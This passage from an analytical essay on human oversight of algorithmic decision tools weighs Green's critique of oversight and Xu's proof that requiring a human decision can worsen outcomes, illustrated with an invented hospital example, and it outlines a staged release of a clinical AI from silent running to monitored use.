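Some of the evidence is more favourable to people than Green suggests. The Dane County judge did better than the tool on violent crime, at least if both kinds of error count equally. Green mentions that screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's mistakes. It is also hard to tell whether a judge was wrong to detain someone against an algorithm's advice, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released (the selective labels problem). The evidence supports Green's demand that agencies test oversight before relying on it, but it doesn't establish that people are always poor overseers.

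The best reply to Green is that a person contributes things that accuracy does not measure. One is context, since a screener hears how frightened a caller sounds and a judge may hear a threat that isn't in the file. Green accepts that decisions involving ethical judgment and individual circumstances need a person. Another is *contestability*, meaning that someone affected by a decision can challenge it. Suppose two benefits offices each wrongly reject 10 of 100 claims, but only one has an official who hears complaints, and she corrects 6 of the 10 within a week. The offices' first decisions are equally accurate, but the one with the official treats people better. Finally, a named official can give reasons and can lose her job for making bad decisions.

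An official can supply context that an algorithm lacks only if the official has the time, information and power to change the outcome. The need for context is also a better reason to involve a person than to give that person an algorithm. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, after seeing a risk score. An algorithm could therefore lead officials to neglect the context they were there to supply. An agency can check for this by recording how often people appeal, how many appeals succeed and how long corrections take.

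### When requiring a human decision makes things worse

Even a person who reasons perfectly can make a system's decisions worse. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves this for a model in which an organisation sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts on it or lets a person decide. The person has extra information but may weigh the possible harms differently than the organisation does.

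In an invented example, a hospital considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a needless treatment, so it wants doctors to treat any patient whose probability of illness is above 10 per cent. The doctor considers it only four times as bad, so she treats above 20 per cent. The AI gives each of 100 patients a 25 per cent chance of being ill, and from that estimate alone both the hospital and the doctor would treat them all. But the doctor can also look for a physical sign. The table compares a sign that is weakly linked to the illness with one that is more strongly linked, counting a needless treatment as 1 unit of harm and a missed illness as 9.

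| | Weak sign | Strong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without the sign | 60, of whom 9 are ill | 60, of whom 3 are ill |
| Patients with the sign | 40, of whom 16 are ill | 40, of whom 22 are ill |
| Harm if the hospital treats everyone | 75 | 75 |
| Harm if the doctor decides | 105 | 45 |

Patients without the weak sign have a 15 per cent chance of being ill. The doctor leaves them untreated, although the hospital would have treated them. She misses 9 illnesses (81 units) and gives 24 needless treatments. Patients without the strong sign have only a 5 per cent chance of being ill, so the hospital would also leave them untreated. Xu proves that letting the person decide is strictly better only if the organisation would make the same decisions after seeing the person's information.

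More information can also make the doctor's decisions worse. With no sign to look for, she would treat everyone and the harm would be 75, but the weak sign raises it to 105.

"Worse" here means worse by the hospital's values. By the doctor's weights, treating everyone causes 75 units of harm, while her decisions with the weak sign cause 60. Patients might agree with her. The proof shows that harmful cases exist whenever the two sides' values differ and the person's information is imperfect, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

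Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system and override it. Xu applies the result to the article as if it required that the person always decide. The result applies more directly to Canada's rule for federal agencies, which, according to Green, requires a human to make the final decision when an agency uses a high-risk system.

### Three positions on deployment

One position is that a person should always make the decision. This keeps context in view, preserves the right to challenge a decision, and leaves disputed value judgments to someone who can be held accountable. It can also lead to more mistakes. In the fracture example, keeping the less skilful doctor in charge leads to three more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients than using the AI's answers.

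The opposite position is that an AI should decide wherever it does better alone. Those three patients are the best argument for it, and passport gates already work this way for ordinary cases. But "better" has to be judged on outcomes that someone can confirm, by values that the people affected can accept. A better average may also hide harm to a smaller group. Staff may lose the practice they need when the system fails, and someone still has to hear complaints.

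The third position is to withhold a system until an adequate test exists. Green supports this for high-stakes government decisions, and EASA applied it to the most critical aircraft components. Withholding avoids relying on people as an untested safeguard, but a clinic that rejects an AI adviser because nobody has proved that it helps patients will go on making errors that the adviser might have caught. And if developers had to prove that a primary-care adviser reduces deaths, few advisers would ever pass, because the trials would have to be so large.

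Green draws on all three positions. He would first ban some uses, including police face recognition, which he considers unjust no matter how accurate it becomes. For other uses, he looks at how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
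| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

Where the table says "mostly or only people", Green would involve an algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

The same level of authority may not suit every feature of a product. In a triage adviser, for example, a developer could let the system detect internal bleeding automatically once tests against confirmed diagnoses showed that it did so better than medics. A medic could still choose the order of treatment. The developer could leave out any feature that ranks casualties by moral merit, since no test could show that the ranking was correct and the Geneva Convention prohibits it.

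### Releasing a system in stages

A deployer can reduce the risk by giving a system more influence only as the evidence improves. A hospital could do this in four stages.

In *silent running*, the software processes live cases but the staff treating the patients do not see its output. The hospital can find out whether the software works with the hospital's machines and patients. If later tests establish the correct diagnoses, the hospital can also fill in the four boxes of the fracture table, because the AI has not influenced the doctors. If the AI and the doctors are wrong about the same patients, the hospital can rule out a large gain from choosing between their answers. If it finds no dangerous errors in 300 independent cases, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such errors is below about 1 per cent. It still won't know how doctors will respond to the advice. For a triage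 order with no correct answer, silent running shows only how often the adviser and the medics differ.

Next, a small group of staff uses the system under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, covers this stage. It lists what researchers should report, including how users interacted with the system, what errors occurred and how users learned, but it doesn't set a pass mark. With 14 users, researchers have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that affects one user in five. They can therefore rule out common design failures, like the advice button that Kenyan clinicians often left unpressed, but they can't rule out rare harms or show that patients do better.

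A randomized trial can put limits on how much the system helps or harms patients compared with current practice. In the Kenyan trial, for example, the confidence interval makes an increase of more than 8 per cent in the odds of treatment failure unlikely. For deaths and hospital admissions, the interval was too wide to rule out a near doubling of the odds. Without a group in which the AI decides alone, or some other way to estimate that result, a trial also cannot rule out that clinicians made the decisions worse than the AI would have made them alone.

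The last stage is monitored use, which can reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect reliably. If a system seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that uses it on 4,700 patients has only about a 37 per cent chance of including at least one such case. A hospital would need about 30,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance, and staff would still have to recognise that the system caused the harm. Without a comparison group, the hospital also can't tell whether the system caused a more general change in patients' health.

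Passing one stage does not justify giving the system more authority than it had in that stage. EASA notes that most aviation companies plan to start with AI that assists people and move towards autonomy. But a pilot who chooses among an AI's suggestions (Level 1) is doing a different job from one who watches it act (Level 2), so good results at Level 1 do not show that Level 2 is safe.

Before monitored use begins, the hospital should write down which results would make it stop using the AI and who can order the stop. When the vendor releases an update, the hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one and look for new errors in cases that doctors have stopped checking. If it finds many, doctors should try the new version under supervision before it replaces the old one.
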